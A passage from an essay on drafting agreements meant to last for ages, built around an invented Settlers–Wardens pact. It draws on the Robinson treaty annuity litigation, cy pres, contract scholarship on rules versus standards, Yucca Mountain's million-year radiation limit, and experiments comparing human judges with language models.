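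The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously found a single annuity with what it called a "soft cap". Up to $4, the Crown has to raise the annuity whenever its revenue allows. Beyond $4, the Crown may decide whether to raise the annuity and by how much, but it has to consider the question from time to time and decide honourably. The courts can review what the Crown does.

To reach this reading, the court looked for the common intention of both sides in 1850. Robinson's diary and official report survive, but the records of the chiefs' speeches are lost. The court therefore also relied on Anishinaabe principles, including the idea that the parties to a relationship must keep renewing it. It held that treaty rights are not frozen on the day of signing, although a court may not go beyond what the words can realistically mean.

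The court declined to calculate what the Crown owed because an increase depends on many competing public needs, which it thought a government could weigh better than a judge. It told the Crown to negotiate with the Superior First Nations and, if they failed to agree within six months, to set an amount itself. The trial court could then review the amount and how the Crown had arrived at it. The Huron First Nations had already settled their claims for past breaches for $10 billion, half from Canada and half from Ontario.

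#### How the Crown arrived at $3.6 billion

The negotiations failed. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), the two governments together offered $3 billion in December 2024, and the First Nations asked for $35.7 billion the following month. On 27 January 2025 the Crown set the compensation at $3.6 billion.

Canada and Ontario justified that total in incompatible ways. Canada estimated the net revenue from the territory, with interest, at $11.152 billion and allotted 27 percent of it, about $3 billion, to the First Nations. It then added $300 million to its half of that share, $1.5 billion. Ontario estimated the revenue at only $2.7 billion but allotted all of it, then added $675 million for taxes it had collected indirectly and $225 million "in a spirit of generosity". Each government ended up owing $1.8 billion, which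 the judge called an "unexplained coincidence".

She nevertheless let the amount stand in February 2026 because it fell within the range of honourable results. The First Nations had argued for between $20.1 billion and $46.9 billion. So even after a court had found a long and serious breach, the party that broke the promise chose the compensation, and she upheld that choice although its two halves contradicted each other. Review under this kind of standard can force a government to give reasons, but it may not narrow the result much.

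The annuity itself was still $4 when the judge ruled. In September 2025, Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) said the government was working with the First Nations and Ontario on a process for updating it.

#### Why nobody performed the promise

The phrase "from time to time" sets no date, so there was never a day on which the Crown had plainly missed a review. The treaties also didn't appoint anybody to check whether the territory's revenue justified an increase. The Crown collected the revenue, kept the accounts and decided whether to pay more out of its own funds. The Anishinaabe could complain, but from 1927 to 1951 Canadian law made it an offence to raise money from Indigenous people for such claims without the government's consent.

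The $4 figure in the clause probably made things worse. Ontario acknowledged that the prevailing view around 1900 was that the annuity could not exceed $4, although the text expressly allowed a larger sum. An official could apply "$4" without any inquiry, while the words after it required a decision. A drafter who puts a figure into a standard as an example or a first step should expect people to apply the figure as if it were the whole standard.

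By the time the courts intervened, the delay had made the right amount very hard to work out. The public accounts did not separate the treaty territory from the rest of the province, so economists had to estimate its share of 170 years of income and expenses. Ontario's estimate of net revenue rose from minus $4.2 billion at trial to plus $2.7 billion afterwards.

The interest rate mattered even more. A dollar owed since 1875 grows to about $2,300 in 150 years at 5.3 percent, the rate Canada used, and to about $34,000 at the 7.2 percent the First Nations preferred. Over several thousand years, either rate would turn a single missed payment into more energy than the Settlers could ever capture. The invented agreement therefore needs a fixed rule for arrears, such as the missed amount plus a tenth, even if everything else about the payment is left open.

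Late enforcement is also expensive. ILR Today's *Notice to Beneficiaries of the Robinson Huron Treaty* reports that the Huron litigation fund paid its lawyers $510 million, and that a court cut the fee to $23 million in October 2025, or about $40 million with earlier fees. *Legal team appeals ruling slashing $255M contingency fee to $40M* (Singh, 2026) reports that the lawyers have appealed, but puts the original fee at $255 million. Even $40 million would pay the whole Huron annuity, at $4 a year each for about 30,000 people, for more than 300 years.

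#### Why the promise was still worth having

Even so, the clause eventually produced far more than a fixed sum would have. The Huron settlement comes to about $334,000 for each of the 29,926 beneficiaries counted in 2017, and the Superior payment comes to about $266,000 for each of 13,546. If the treaties had fixed the annuity at the $10 Shingwaukonse wanted, each person would have been entitled to $1,750 over 175 years. The per-person figures somewhat overstate the clause's benefit, because today's beneficiaries are receiving compensation for payments the Crown withheld from their ancestors.

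*Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation is suing Canada over its annuity under Treaty 8, which has been $5 a person since 1899. At 2 percent inflation, $5 would now buy what about 40 cents bought then. Allan Adam, the First Nation's chief, says his ancestors signed expecting the benefits to keep their value. Treaty 8 states only the amount, without the written promise of increases that the Robinson First Nations could point to, so his First Nation has to persuade a court that such a promise existed outside the text.

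A fixed percentage would have been a stronger alternative to an intent-based clause than a fixed sum. The treaties could have promised a tenth of the Crown's net revenue from the land, a fixed rule under which payments would have risen with revenue. The Anishinaabe could then have proved a breach in any year they received less. They would still have had to argue about what counts as net revenue, the subject of most of the expert evidence in 2023, but probably not about whether the Crown owed more than $4.

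The Anishinaabe also had legal protection that the Wardens would lack. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, and its courts hold the Crown to a special duty of honour toward Indigenous peoples. The state that made the promise still exists and obeys its judges. If the Settlers ignored a similar promise for 150,000 years, the Wardens might have no court that could enforce it.

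### When the purpose is achieved

A stated purpose can also stop being a useful guide once somebody achieves it. Courts have long dealt with this in charitable trusts through a doctrine called cy pres, from the Norman French for "as near as possible". If a charitable purpose becomes impossible or pointless, a court can redirect the money to a similar one, provided the donor had a broader charitable aim.

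Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to trustees to create public sentiment that would end slavery in the United States, and $2,000 to help people who had escaped from it. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, while the will was still in dispute. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the highest court of Massachusetts refused to let the gifts lapse. It directed the $10,000 to the education of formerly enslaved people in the South and the $2,000 to Black people in need in and around Boston.

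Jackson's trustees included William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, who had campaigned beside him for years. They disagreed about how to spend the larger sum. Garrison wanted to fund education, and Phillips wanted to support an antislavery newspaper that was now campaigning for Black men's right to vote. Both uses continued Jackson's work in some sense, and the court had to choose.

This is discouraging for any clause that relies on what the signatories would have judged. Six years after Jackson's death, two close allies he had chosen himself could not agree on his wishes. An interpreter of the invented agreement would have to reconstruct the wishes of two societies after a much longer time.

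Cy pres also suits a gift better than a bargain. Jackson had already given his money away, so the court only had to find a good use for it. If the Wardens' regions became impossible to disturb and no longer needed guarding, the Wardens might ask the Settlers to send the energy to the nearest similar purpose, such as restoring damaged regions elsewhere. The Settlers would reply that they had agreed to supply energy for guarding, which was no longer needed. Both positions are reasonable, and looking for the signatories' broader aim will not settle the dispute if the two groups had different aims. A purpose clause in a trade should therefore include a rule for what happens when the purpose ends, even if the rule is only that the transfers stop.

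### Whether old intentions should bind new people

The problems so far concern how to find out what the signatories intended. A more basic objection is that those intentions should matter less to people who no longer share the signatories' values.

In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, Bagchi argues that theories of contract overrate the freedom people gain by binding themselves. People have limited knowledge and conflicting commitments, so they ought to keep revising what they value. A binding promise favors their earlier values over their later ones. Some people value constancy and others value growth, and a liberal state should not take sides by enforcing promises simply because someone made them. Bagchi concludes that contract law needs another justification.

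The legal philosopher Dori Kimel suggested that people can protect themselves by promising less, for example by promising only to try. Bagchi replies that this still lets the earlier self decide, since someone who has no doubts when promising won't add conditions. A promise to do something "unless I change my mind" also hardly counts as a promise.

Her argument concerns individuals who change their minds, but it seems stronger for agreements between generations, because a Settler born in the year 500,000 never held the signatories' values. It applies especially to clauses that appeal to the signatories' judgement. Like a fixed definition, such a clause restricts what the Settler may do, but it also makes the signatories' moral outlook the test of what is allowed, even if everyone has long since rejected that outlook.

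The main reply is that the other side gave something up in return for the promise. The Anishinaabe gave up their land in 1850, and the Crown opened it to miners and settlers. A Canadian government that came to see treaty annuities as outdated could not, on that ground alone, keep the land and stop paying. Likewise, the Wardens stopped opposing the Settlers' expansion in exchange for the terms of the agreement. The Settlers of the year 500,000 never promised anything themselves, but they live in galaxies their ancestors obtained through that agreement. Bagchi accepts part of this, since she says contract law does not entitle people to impose losses on others to indulge their own changes of mind.

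That reply doesn't support full enforcement. If breaking the agreement is wrong because it imposes a loss, the Settlers could perhaps leave by compensating for that loss, much as a company that breaks a contract usually pays damages. This might work for the payment term, since the Settlers could hand over enough energy to guard the Wardens' regions permanently. It works badly for territory, because nobody can restore a wilderness after settling it. Under the conduct term, the worst losses would fall on the suffering minds, and compensating the Wardens would do nothing for those minds.

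It also fails if both groups change. Suppose the Settlers and the Wardens both come to think that wilderness has no value. Neither would consider itself worse off if the energy payments stopped, but an unamendable agreement would still require them. The signatories could prevent this by letting the two groups release each other whenever both consent. They would have to decide whether that power extends to the conduct term, which protects minds that would have no say in the release.

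Reading the words with present understandings would let the agreement follow people's values as they changed, which might seem to answer Bagchi. But if only the Settlers' values change and the interpreter adopts their new meaning of "wild", the Wardens lose what they bargained for without agreeing to the change. A drafter who chooses between past and present meanings therefore also decides which group bears the loss when the other changes its mind.

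## Check that compliance can be predicted and verified

A party needs to be able to predict what an agreement will require before it acts, and the other side needs to be able to verify afterwards that it complied. The Crown's promise of 1850 failed the Anishinaabe in both respects. Nobody could work out beforehand how large an increase the Crown would owe, and the Anishinaabe struggled to prove what the land had earned because the Crown kept the accounts.

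### A term can have one without the other

*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) quotes an example from the economist Oliver Hart, in which one party promises another £1 million for making a certain investment. Both may know exactly what the promise requires, but a court cannot enforce it if no outsider can find out whether the investment took place. Hart had a similar problem with the book that contained the example. Anybody could read it and judge its quality, but neither he nor his publisher could have proved to a court that it met a set standard, so his royalties depended on sales.

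In *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.* (1978), by contrast, compliance was easier to verify than to predict. Falstaff had bought most of another brewer's distribution network, partly in return for 50 cents on every barrel sold over six years, and had promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of two similar brewers, Rheingold and Schaefer. The figures were easy to get, so checking Falstaff's performance was fairly simple once the judge had chosen that benchmark. But the contract didn't mention either brewer, and Falstaff had to decide how hard to sell its beer before anybody had chosen a benchmark.

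The Settlers and the Wardens could write terms of all four kinds:

| | Breach is easy to prove | Breach is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to predict** | "Remove no star from a galaxy in Schedule A." | "Never run this program on any computer." |
| **Hard to predict** | "Do not dim a galaxy by an unreasonable amount." | "Treat every mind you create with reasonable kindness." |

Replacing a standard with a fixed definition usually makes a term more predictable, but it may not make compliance any easier to verify. No matter how precisely the Wardens describe the forbidden program, they can't see inside the Settlers' computers.

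### Paying at signing or paying in court

Scott and Triantis start from the fact that courts almost never observe performance. Even if a contract calls for a part exactly 0.0025 inches wide, the judge listens to experts who disagree about its width rather than measuring it. Courts rely on proxies, facts that stand in for performance. The parties can specify the proxy at signing with a precise term ("a widget weighing ten pounds"), or they can use a vague one ("a widget of merchantable quality") and leave the court to decide whether weight, color or something else matters, and how much.

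Firms evidently use contract terms that courts cannot easily verify, although economists had often predicted that they would avoid them. Of 24,965 contracts in a database that Scott and Triantis searched in 2005, 17 percent contained "best efforts" and 53 percent contained "reasonable".

They give several reasons why this can be rational. Like Kaplow, they note that a court has to deal only with the situation that arises, and they add that the parties can avoid the cost of litigation by settling. The court also has the benefit of hindsight.

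A vague term can also be harder to game. Baseball teams rarely pay players by the home run, because a player would then swing for home runs when the team needed something else. They are more likely to pay a bonus for winning an award based on overall performance. Similarly, a seller who knows that widgets will be judged only by weight might buy a crooked scale. If the court could choose any of five proxies for quality, faking all five may cost the seller more than making a good widget.

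Enforcement doesn't have to be very accurate to work. In one of their examples, a premium veneer costs the seller $200 more than an ordinary one, and the contract sets damages at $400 for using the ordinary one. By the time of the trial the buyer has used the widget, so the court makes mistakes. If it holds the seller liable 75 percent of the time when she used the ordinary veneer, and less than 25 percent of the time when she used the premium one, she does better to comply. In general, a party complies if

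(q₁ − q₀)·D > s,

where q₁ is the chance of liability after a breach, q₀ the chance of liability after compliance, D the penalty, and s what the party saves by breaching. In the example, the difference between the two chances must exceed 200/400, or one half.

The condition also applies to fixed definitions. If inspectors catch 1 percent of the computers that secretly run a forbidden program and wrongly accuse 0.1 percent of innocent ones, the penalty must be more than 111 times what the Settlers save by cheating to deter them. The Wardens could ask for a penalty that large, but one innocent operator in a thousand would have to pay it.

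Scott and Triantis point out that a court's hindsight is a reason to use vague terms only if the uncertainty has cleared up before the party must perform, because the party can then guess which proxy the court will choose. If the party has to act earlier, hindsight may be a drawback.

### The case for keeping to the text

In *Contract Interpretation Redux*, Schwartz and Scott (2010) argue that business firms usually want courts to interpret a contract from the document, the parties' formal claims and an account of what the parties did, leaving out earlier negotiations, past dealings and trade custom. This approach is called textualism. Its opponents, called contextualists, would admit more background evidence.

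Schwartz and Scott accept that more evidence makes interpretation more accurate, but they doubt that firms want to pay for it. Suppose a court that reads only the contract has a 10 percent chance of wrongly favoring the buyer by 20 and an equal chance of wrongly favoring the seller by 20. These errors cancel on average, so a firm that cares only about its expected profit would not spend 5 on a longer trial to remove them. Schwartz and Sepe (2024) describe a second motive for textualist courts, the belief that limiting the evidence makes rulings more predictable.

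Schwartz and Scott count 38 American states that follow the textualist approach and nine that follow the contextualist one. This is only indirect evidence of what firms want, because judges choose the approach and firms cannot simply write either one into a contract. Schwartz and Scott think firms should be able to choose, with textualism as the default.

Robert Scott co-wrote both articles, and they conflict less than they might seem to, because how vague to make a term and how much evidence to let the interpreter hear are separate choices. A court can decide what "best efforts" requires without reading letters from the negotiations. Scott and Triantis also advise courts to treat a contract made up entirely of precise terms as an instruction not to go beyond those terms.

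The case for narrow evidence is weaker when a great deal depends on one interpretation. Schwartz and Scott concede that firms will pay for accuracy in a "bet the ranch" contract, and an agreement that divides the galaxies is surely one. The two groups may still disagree about how much accuracy to seek. If the Settlers care only about the expected number of flourishing lives, errors in either direction cancel out for them, much as they do for a firm. But if the Wardens mainly want to be sure that some large region stays wild, a gain elsewhere won't make up for losing it.

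The Wardens have a different reason to prefer the text. Both sides can keep the same text, but background evidence doesn't always survive evenly over time. Robinson's diary still exists, for example, while the records of the chiefs' speeches are lost. An interpreter who relied on whatever had survived could make errors that all favored one side, whereas Schwartz and Scott assume that a court's errors are as likely to favor one side as the other. A longer hearing might make this bias worse.

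### When the answer arrives too late

A ship that leaves the Milky Way on the day of signing cannot reach the Andromeda galaxy before the year 2,500,000, so the agreement has to last well over a million years to govern anybody there. A Settler in Andromeda who then asks an interpreter in the Milky Way what a term means will wait another five million years for the reply. If the Settlers start dismantling a star that the agreement protects, observers in the Milky Way will see it 2.5 million years later, and their objection will take another 2.5 million years to arrive.

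Settlers can sometimes wait for an answer without losing much. The Sun has about five billion years of fuel left, and a similar star would use only a thousandth of that while the question and the answer were in transit. Patient Settlers could wait for one ruling about such a star, but they couldn't wait for a ruling on everything they do. They would also lose the most massive stars by waiting, because those burn out within a few million years.

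So a party in Andromeda usually has to act on its best guess. How much harm a wrong guess does depends on whether the party can correct the act later.

### Whether a mistake can be corrected

*Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) analyzes a regulator that doesn't know how much its requirements will cost. In the main example, a precaution is worth 0.5 to the rest of society. It costs some firms 0.1 and others 1, and each firm knows only its own cost. The regulator must hold every firm to the same requirement. Any share of low-cost firms, from none to all, is equally likely.

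Under a rule, the regulator decides before anybody acts. On average, half the firms have low costs, so the precaution would cost 0.55 per firm and bring a benefit of 0.5. The regulator therefore doesn't require it, and society gains nothing.

Under a standard, the firms act first. Those with low costs take the precaution and the others don't, which reveals how many firms are of each kind. If more than 55 percent took it, the regulator requires every firm to take it. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the firms that took the precaution abandon it. Either way, some firms guessed wrong and must pay 0.05 to switch. The average gain is still 0.076 per firm, compared with zero under the rule.

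Their formulas also show what happens when changing course costs more:

| Cost of changing course | Average gain under the standard | Average gain under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Anything above 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The gain disappears above 0.1 because abandoning the precaution then costs a low-cost firm more than keeping it. These firms would keep it whatever the regulator decided, so the regulator would have no reason to impose it on the high-cost firms too and would always choose the lenient requirement. Since every firm can foresee this, none takes the precaution, and the regulator learns nothing.

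The Settlers and the Wardens are more like one huge firm than many small ones, and a huge firm knows that its own behaviour will influence the requirement. In Kotowski and colleagues' separate analysis of this case, if the precaution is worth 0.75 and the firm is equally likely to have high or low costs, a rule that requires the precaution gains 0.2 on average. The standard also gains 0.2 when changing course costs 0.05, and it gains 0.225 when changing course costs 0.2. When changing course costs 0.7, the standard gains nothing, because the firm skips the precaution, knowing that the regulator will find a late correction too wasteful to order.

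Sparing a star is a precaution of this kind. Once the Settlers have burned its hydrogen, no interpreter can order them to spare it, so the loss is effectively impossible to correct. An intent-based clause would encourage them to burn the hydrogen first and argue about what the clause meant afterwards. Fines could discourage this, but Kotowski and colleagues rule them out, and a fine works only if somebody can prove the breach.

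If the Settlers instead spare a star they could have used, the mistake is easy to fix, because most of the star's fuel will still be there when they learn of the error. The model is simplified so that both kinds of mistake are equally hard to correct, but wrongly using up a star is much harder to correct than wrongly sparing one. This difference favors a fixed ban on using up the Wardens' stars, even one that covers some stars unnecessarily.

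Energy payments are much easier to correct, because the Settlers can make up a shortfall later, but the shortfall can grow large over long distances. A Settler 50,000 light-years from the interpreter will make 100,000 yearly payments in the time it takes to ask for and receive a ruling. If each payment is one unit short, the Settler will owe 100,000 units. The conduct term is closer to the case of the star, because switching off a suffering mind doesn't undo what it has already felt.

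### An interpreter in every region

The signatories could avoid much of the delay by placing an identical interpreter in every region. Anyone unsure of a term could then ask the local copy before acting.

This could greatly reduce the advice cost. In the worked example that broke even at 400 acts, the standard cost an extra 2.5 per act in advice and disputes. If consulting the local copy costs 0.1, and everybody asks and obeys, that falls to 0.1. A rule that costs 1,000 more to draft then breaks even only after 10,000 acts. But if every consultation requires a full hearing costing 50, asking before each act costs twenty times the original 2.5. Local interpreters save money only if they are cheap to ask or if one answer covers many acts.

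Identical interpreters can also disagree if they hear different evidence. A copy in Andromeda might rule that a galaxy with ten thousand research stations is still wild, after hearing that the stations disturb nothing. A copy in the Milky Way might rule that it isn't, after hearing a case in which the stations did cause a disturbance. If each copy treats its own ruling as a precedent, their decisions could diverge for 2.5 million years before either learned of the other's ruling. Experiments are needed to measure how consistently human or machine judges answer even the same question.

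The signatories could stop the copies from learning anything after signing. Every copy would then give the same answer to the same question for as long as it worked properly. But all the answers would be fixed on the day of signing, including answers to questions nobody had asked yet. Kaplow's test is how much people can know about a term's content before they act. By that test, such an interpreter is close to a very long rule, and like any rule it can go out of date.

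A compromise would let each copy use new scientific evidence but not treat its past rulings as binding. Two copies with the same evidence would then agree, and a party that knew the evidence could predict the answer. Under any of these arrangements, a Settler with unlimited access to advice could put a million versions of a plan to the local copy and carry out the worst one it allowed.

### A radiation limit for a million years

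The United States already has a regulation with a compliance period of a million years, for a proposed nuclear waste repository under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. According to eCFR's *Public Health and Environmental Standards for Disposal*, the government's continuously updated online version of the regulation, releases may expose a person to at most 15 millirems of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years, and at most 100 millirems a year from then until a million years after disposal.

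The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first standards for Yucca Mountain in 2001, and they set no limit beyond 10,000 years. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* recounts that environmental groups objected because the Department of Energy, which planned to run the site, expected releases to peak after about 400,000 years. In July 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year period. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* explains that the court found the period inconsistent with the National Academy of Sciences' advice to set a limit that applied at the time of greatest risk. The court didn't rule that the standards gave too little protection.

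The agency then had to set a dose limit for the remaining 990,000 years. EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2005) first proposed 350 millirems, which the Department of Energy would have compared with the median of its projected doses. The final 2008 version lowered the limit to 100 millirems and replaced the median with the mean.

The choice of average can determine whether the site passes. Suppose five equally likely projections give doses of 10, 20, 50, 120 and 400 millirems. The median of 50 is within the limit of 100, but the mean of 120 exceeds it.

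#### Whom the limit protects

Nobody can predict how people will live near the mountain in 500,000 years, and the regulation doesn't require such a prediction. The department must assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when it applied for a license. Only the geology, water and climate may change in its analysis.

The limit applies to an imaginary person who lives above the most contaminated groundwater, drinks two liters of well water a day, and eats and lives like the present residents of Amargosa Valley, a nearby town. The department must also consider what would happen if somebody drilling for water with present-day methods accidentally hit the waste, but it only has to consider one such accident.

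This imaginary person is a proxy in Scott and Triantis's sense. The regulation is meant to protect whoever is actually there, but an interpreter can check the effect only on someone whose habits are known. If people in the distant future drink ten liters a day, the repository could comply with the regulation and still expose them to more than 100 millirems.

#### What counts as proof

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such sites, decides compliance from the department's projections before it grants a license, so nobody has to measure a dose in the year 500,000. The commission must find a "reasonable expectation" that doses will stay within the limits. Under the regulation, this requires less than absolute proof, which is impossible over such a period, and the commission must be satisfied on the full record before it.

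The department may also leave out events with less than one chance in 100 million of occurring each year. Over a million years, an event just below that threshold has almost a 1 percent chance of happening. Experts could dispute the scientific estimate that puts a particular kind of eruption above or below the threshold.

So the regulation sets the limit but leaves the commission to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A limit of "no more than 100 millirems" doesn't specify how anyone will show that the site meets it. If the agreement doesn't include a standard of proof, the interpreter will have to supply one.

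The Wardens could still learn from this approach. They cannot watch a machine that the Settlers send to a distant galaxy, but they could examine it before it leaves and demand good evidence that it will keep to the agreement. Both sides could then test a forecast of its behavior at launch, instead of relying on an inspection that might come millions of years too late.

#### Its status in 2026

The regulation was still in force in August 2026, and the EPA can amend it through ordinary public notice and comment. Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t* (2026) reports that Yucca Mountain remains the only permanent repository site designated by law, but that it has never received spent fuel and its license application is suspended.

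*Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants Congress to change the law so that willing states can store the waste. *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026) describes a bill to rule out the site permanently. In November, *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) still described the project as stalled, with waste stored at 80 sites around the country. Eighteen years after the EPA wrote a limit for the next million years, the repository it was meant to apply to does not exist.

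### Who can see a breach

Before accepting any term, a drafter can ask who could see a breach, from where, how long afterward, and with what proof. The answers differ greatly for the three terms of the invented agreement.

| | Payment | Territory | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see a breach? | The Wardens see what arrives, but only the Settlers know how much they captured | Any guard in the galaxy | The Settlers, and perhaps the minds themselves |
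| From where? | The receiving station, or another galaxy if waste heat is the measure | Inside the galaxy, or another galaxy if stars go missing | Inside the computer |
| How late? | Within a year for a missed payment, but up to millions of years for a false total | At once for a guard, and up to millions of years for everybody else | Perhaps never, if the Settlers erase the program |
| With what proof? | Meter records, checked against waste heat | Old and new maps of the sky | A copy of the program and an agreed test for suffering |

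The answers can change how a drafter words a term. A payment set at 1 percent of waste heat is easier to check than one set at 1 percent of captured energy, because heat escapes into space, where others can measure it. The Wardens would still need observers in several directions in case the Settlers aimed their heat away from the Wardens.

Outsiders can't see whether the Settlers comply with the conduct term, however it is worded, but a rule about who must prove what could help. Scott and Triantis describe how American courts handle goods that pass through two carriers and arrive damaged. If the owner handed them over in good condition, the court presumes that the last carrier damaged them unless that carrier shows otherwise. The agreement could similarly presume a breach whenever the Settlers refuse an inspection or cannot produce records of what a computer ran. Honest operators can usually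 prove their case more easily than dishonest ones can fake it, so the rule would burden them relatively little. But inspectors could not distinguish an honest operator who lost the records in an accident from one who destroyed them on purpose.

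## Estimate what machine interpreters would change

Inspections can help the Wardens prove a breach, but they don't help a Settler who wants to know in advance whether a plan is allowed. A machine interpreter might answer that question. If it could do so well and with few resources, intent-based clauses would lose some of their main disadvantages.

### An instruction for each act

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that better prediction will mean lawmakers no longer need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalog of simple commands covering every possible scenario. Anyone facing a legal choice would receive the command that fits it, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. It would be as clear as a rule and as adaptable as a standard.

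A traffic light is a crude micro-directive, since its timing can depend on the traffic but the driver only has to look at the color. If Montana had used micro-directives in 1996, Stanko's dashboard might have shown a limit of 78 for that car on that dry road, and a lower limit when it rained.

In Kaplow's model, somebody can settle a term's content either during drafting or after the act. A micro-directive adds a third option, settling it just before the act. This serves a driver as well as a rule would, but the people who wrote the law may have no idea what instructions the machine will give.

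A machine interpreter would still need a precise goal. If lawmakers told it only to prevent accidents, it would set every speed limit at zero, so they would have to specify how much delay they would accept to avoid one accident. A legislature can pass a limit of 55 without agreeing on that figure. The Settlers and the Wardens would find agreement even harder, because they want different things from the deal. Both can accept a list of galaxies without agreeing on what galaxies are for, but a machine serving both purposes would need a rate for trading flourishing lives against wilderness. When the signatories wrote the goal, they would therefore face the same choice between fixed definitions and intent-based clauses, because they could either set that rate themselves or leave it to the machine.

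Lawmakers can avoid stating a goal if the machine predicts what past judges would have decided. That requires many past cases and a purpose that doesn't shift. The machine would also copy any bias that most of those judges shared, and if it replaced human judges, there would be no new human decisions to correct that bias. The invented agreement would have no past cases except the samples in Schedule C.

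The signatories could seal a finished interpreter on the day of signing and consult it only after somebody has acted. This would stop the Settlers from adjusting a plan until the machine approves it, and neither side could change the interpreter's answers or search them for gaps. But honest Settlers would have to act without knowing the answer, so they would face the same uncertainty as under an ordinary standard.

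### Which costs fall

Micro-directives would greatly reduce what people spend on advice and disputes, which favors standards. Some of this may already be happening in private disputes. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, mentions that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven arbitration platform. Such platforms could settle disputes much faster and more cheaply.

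But machines can also research and draft detailed definitions, which makes rules cheaper too. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* therefore predicts both "computable standards and dynamic rules". In the worked example, a rule cost 1,000 more to draft than a standard and saved 2.5 per act in advice and disputes. The number of acts needed to recover the extra drafting cost depends on which of these costs machines reduce.

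| What becomes ten times cheaper | Extra drafting cost of the rule | Extra cost of the standard per act | Break-even number of acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Advice and disputes | 1,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 |
| Drafting | 100 | 2.5 | 40 |
| All of them | 100 | 0.25 | 400 |

If all the costs fall by the same proportion, the break-even point stays the same, though a wrong choice costs less. The number of disputes may also change. If each dispute costs a tenth as much but people start ten times as many, they will spend as much as before.

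The same comparison applies to rare cases. An earlier example had 10,000 acts divided into 500 kinds of 20 acts each. At the original costs, a separate rule for each kind would be worth writing only if it cost less than 50 (20 × 2.5). Once machines cut the extra cost of the standard from 2.5 to 0.25 per act, each rule would have to cost less than 5.

Over a million years, drafting costs hardly matter, so the choice depends mainly on how much a fixed definition saves per use. If machines cut that saving from 2.5 to 0.25, a standard becomes the better choice at a tenth of the previous loss from an outdated definition. Cheaper advice and disputes therefore favor standards in very long agreements, provided that machines apply the standards well.

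Easier drafting could still help the definition indirectly, because the signatories could add millions of distinctions. These would reduce the loss in every case that somebody can describe at signing, but they would not help with kinds of mind that nobody has thought of yet.

The quality of the machine's judgement could matter more than any of these costs. A machine that answered every question for free but misinterpreted the word "suffers" could do more harm than an old list.

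### How closely human judges follow a rule

Human judges provide a baseline. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 American federal judges realistic materials about an invented car accident and 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied.

Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which follows a traditional rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where judges apply a standard based on how closely each state is connected with the case. The experiment also varied which of the two states was the accident site and which was the parties' shared home, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, for a total of eight versions.

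About 77 percent of the judges followed the law under the rule, and fewer than half did under the standard. Klerman and Spamann still found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, and no evidence that sympathy mattered. The sample was small, about thirty judges for each form. Some judges may have been trying to avoid a cap on damages, and some used the traditional rule even where it didn't apply.

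Whether a judge "followed the law" is also harder to measure under a standard. South Dakota's approach leaves judges some discretion, so a judge who reached the unexpected answer may have used that discretion rather than made a mistake.

Even so, nearly a quarter of the judges departed from a clear rule in a case with one right answer. The experiment removed the threat of appeals and public criticism, which may be a large part of why judges follow the law. An interpreter in a distant galaxy could face neither, so a drafter who expects a fixed definition to settle every case has to ask what would make that interpreter follow it.

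### Language models in the same cases

Eric Posner, who doubted in 1997 that a legislature could use Kaplow's model, has since run experiments on machines. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on an appeal in an international war crimes case. An earlier experiment had given the same case to 31 federal judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

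Sympathy influenced the judges, but not GPT-4o or the students who had taken part in the same experiment. The model and the students both responded strongly to precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

Posner and Saran then repeated the Kansas and Nebraska experiment with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Both models followed the law every time, whether it was a rule or a standard, so in this test a party could have predicted the outcome equally well under either. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School.

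The Settlers and the Wardens might value an interpreter that ignores how sympathetic each side seems. But strict consistency is a drawback when the text is out of date, as Benjamin Franklin's rules for borrowers were. Posner notes that students also tend to apply the law rigidly, and asks whether anybody would want them as judges.

Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The parties to a single dispute might not care, as long as the answer was right, but the reasons matter more over many disputes because people use them to predict later rulings. Suppose a machine forbids a certain mind and cites the mind's speed, but the decision actually depended on the mind's memory. The Settlers could redesign every later mind to run slowly and still break the agreement. They would learn more by testing the machine on many variations of the case than by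 reading its opinion.

### Cases without a textbook answer

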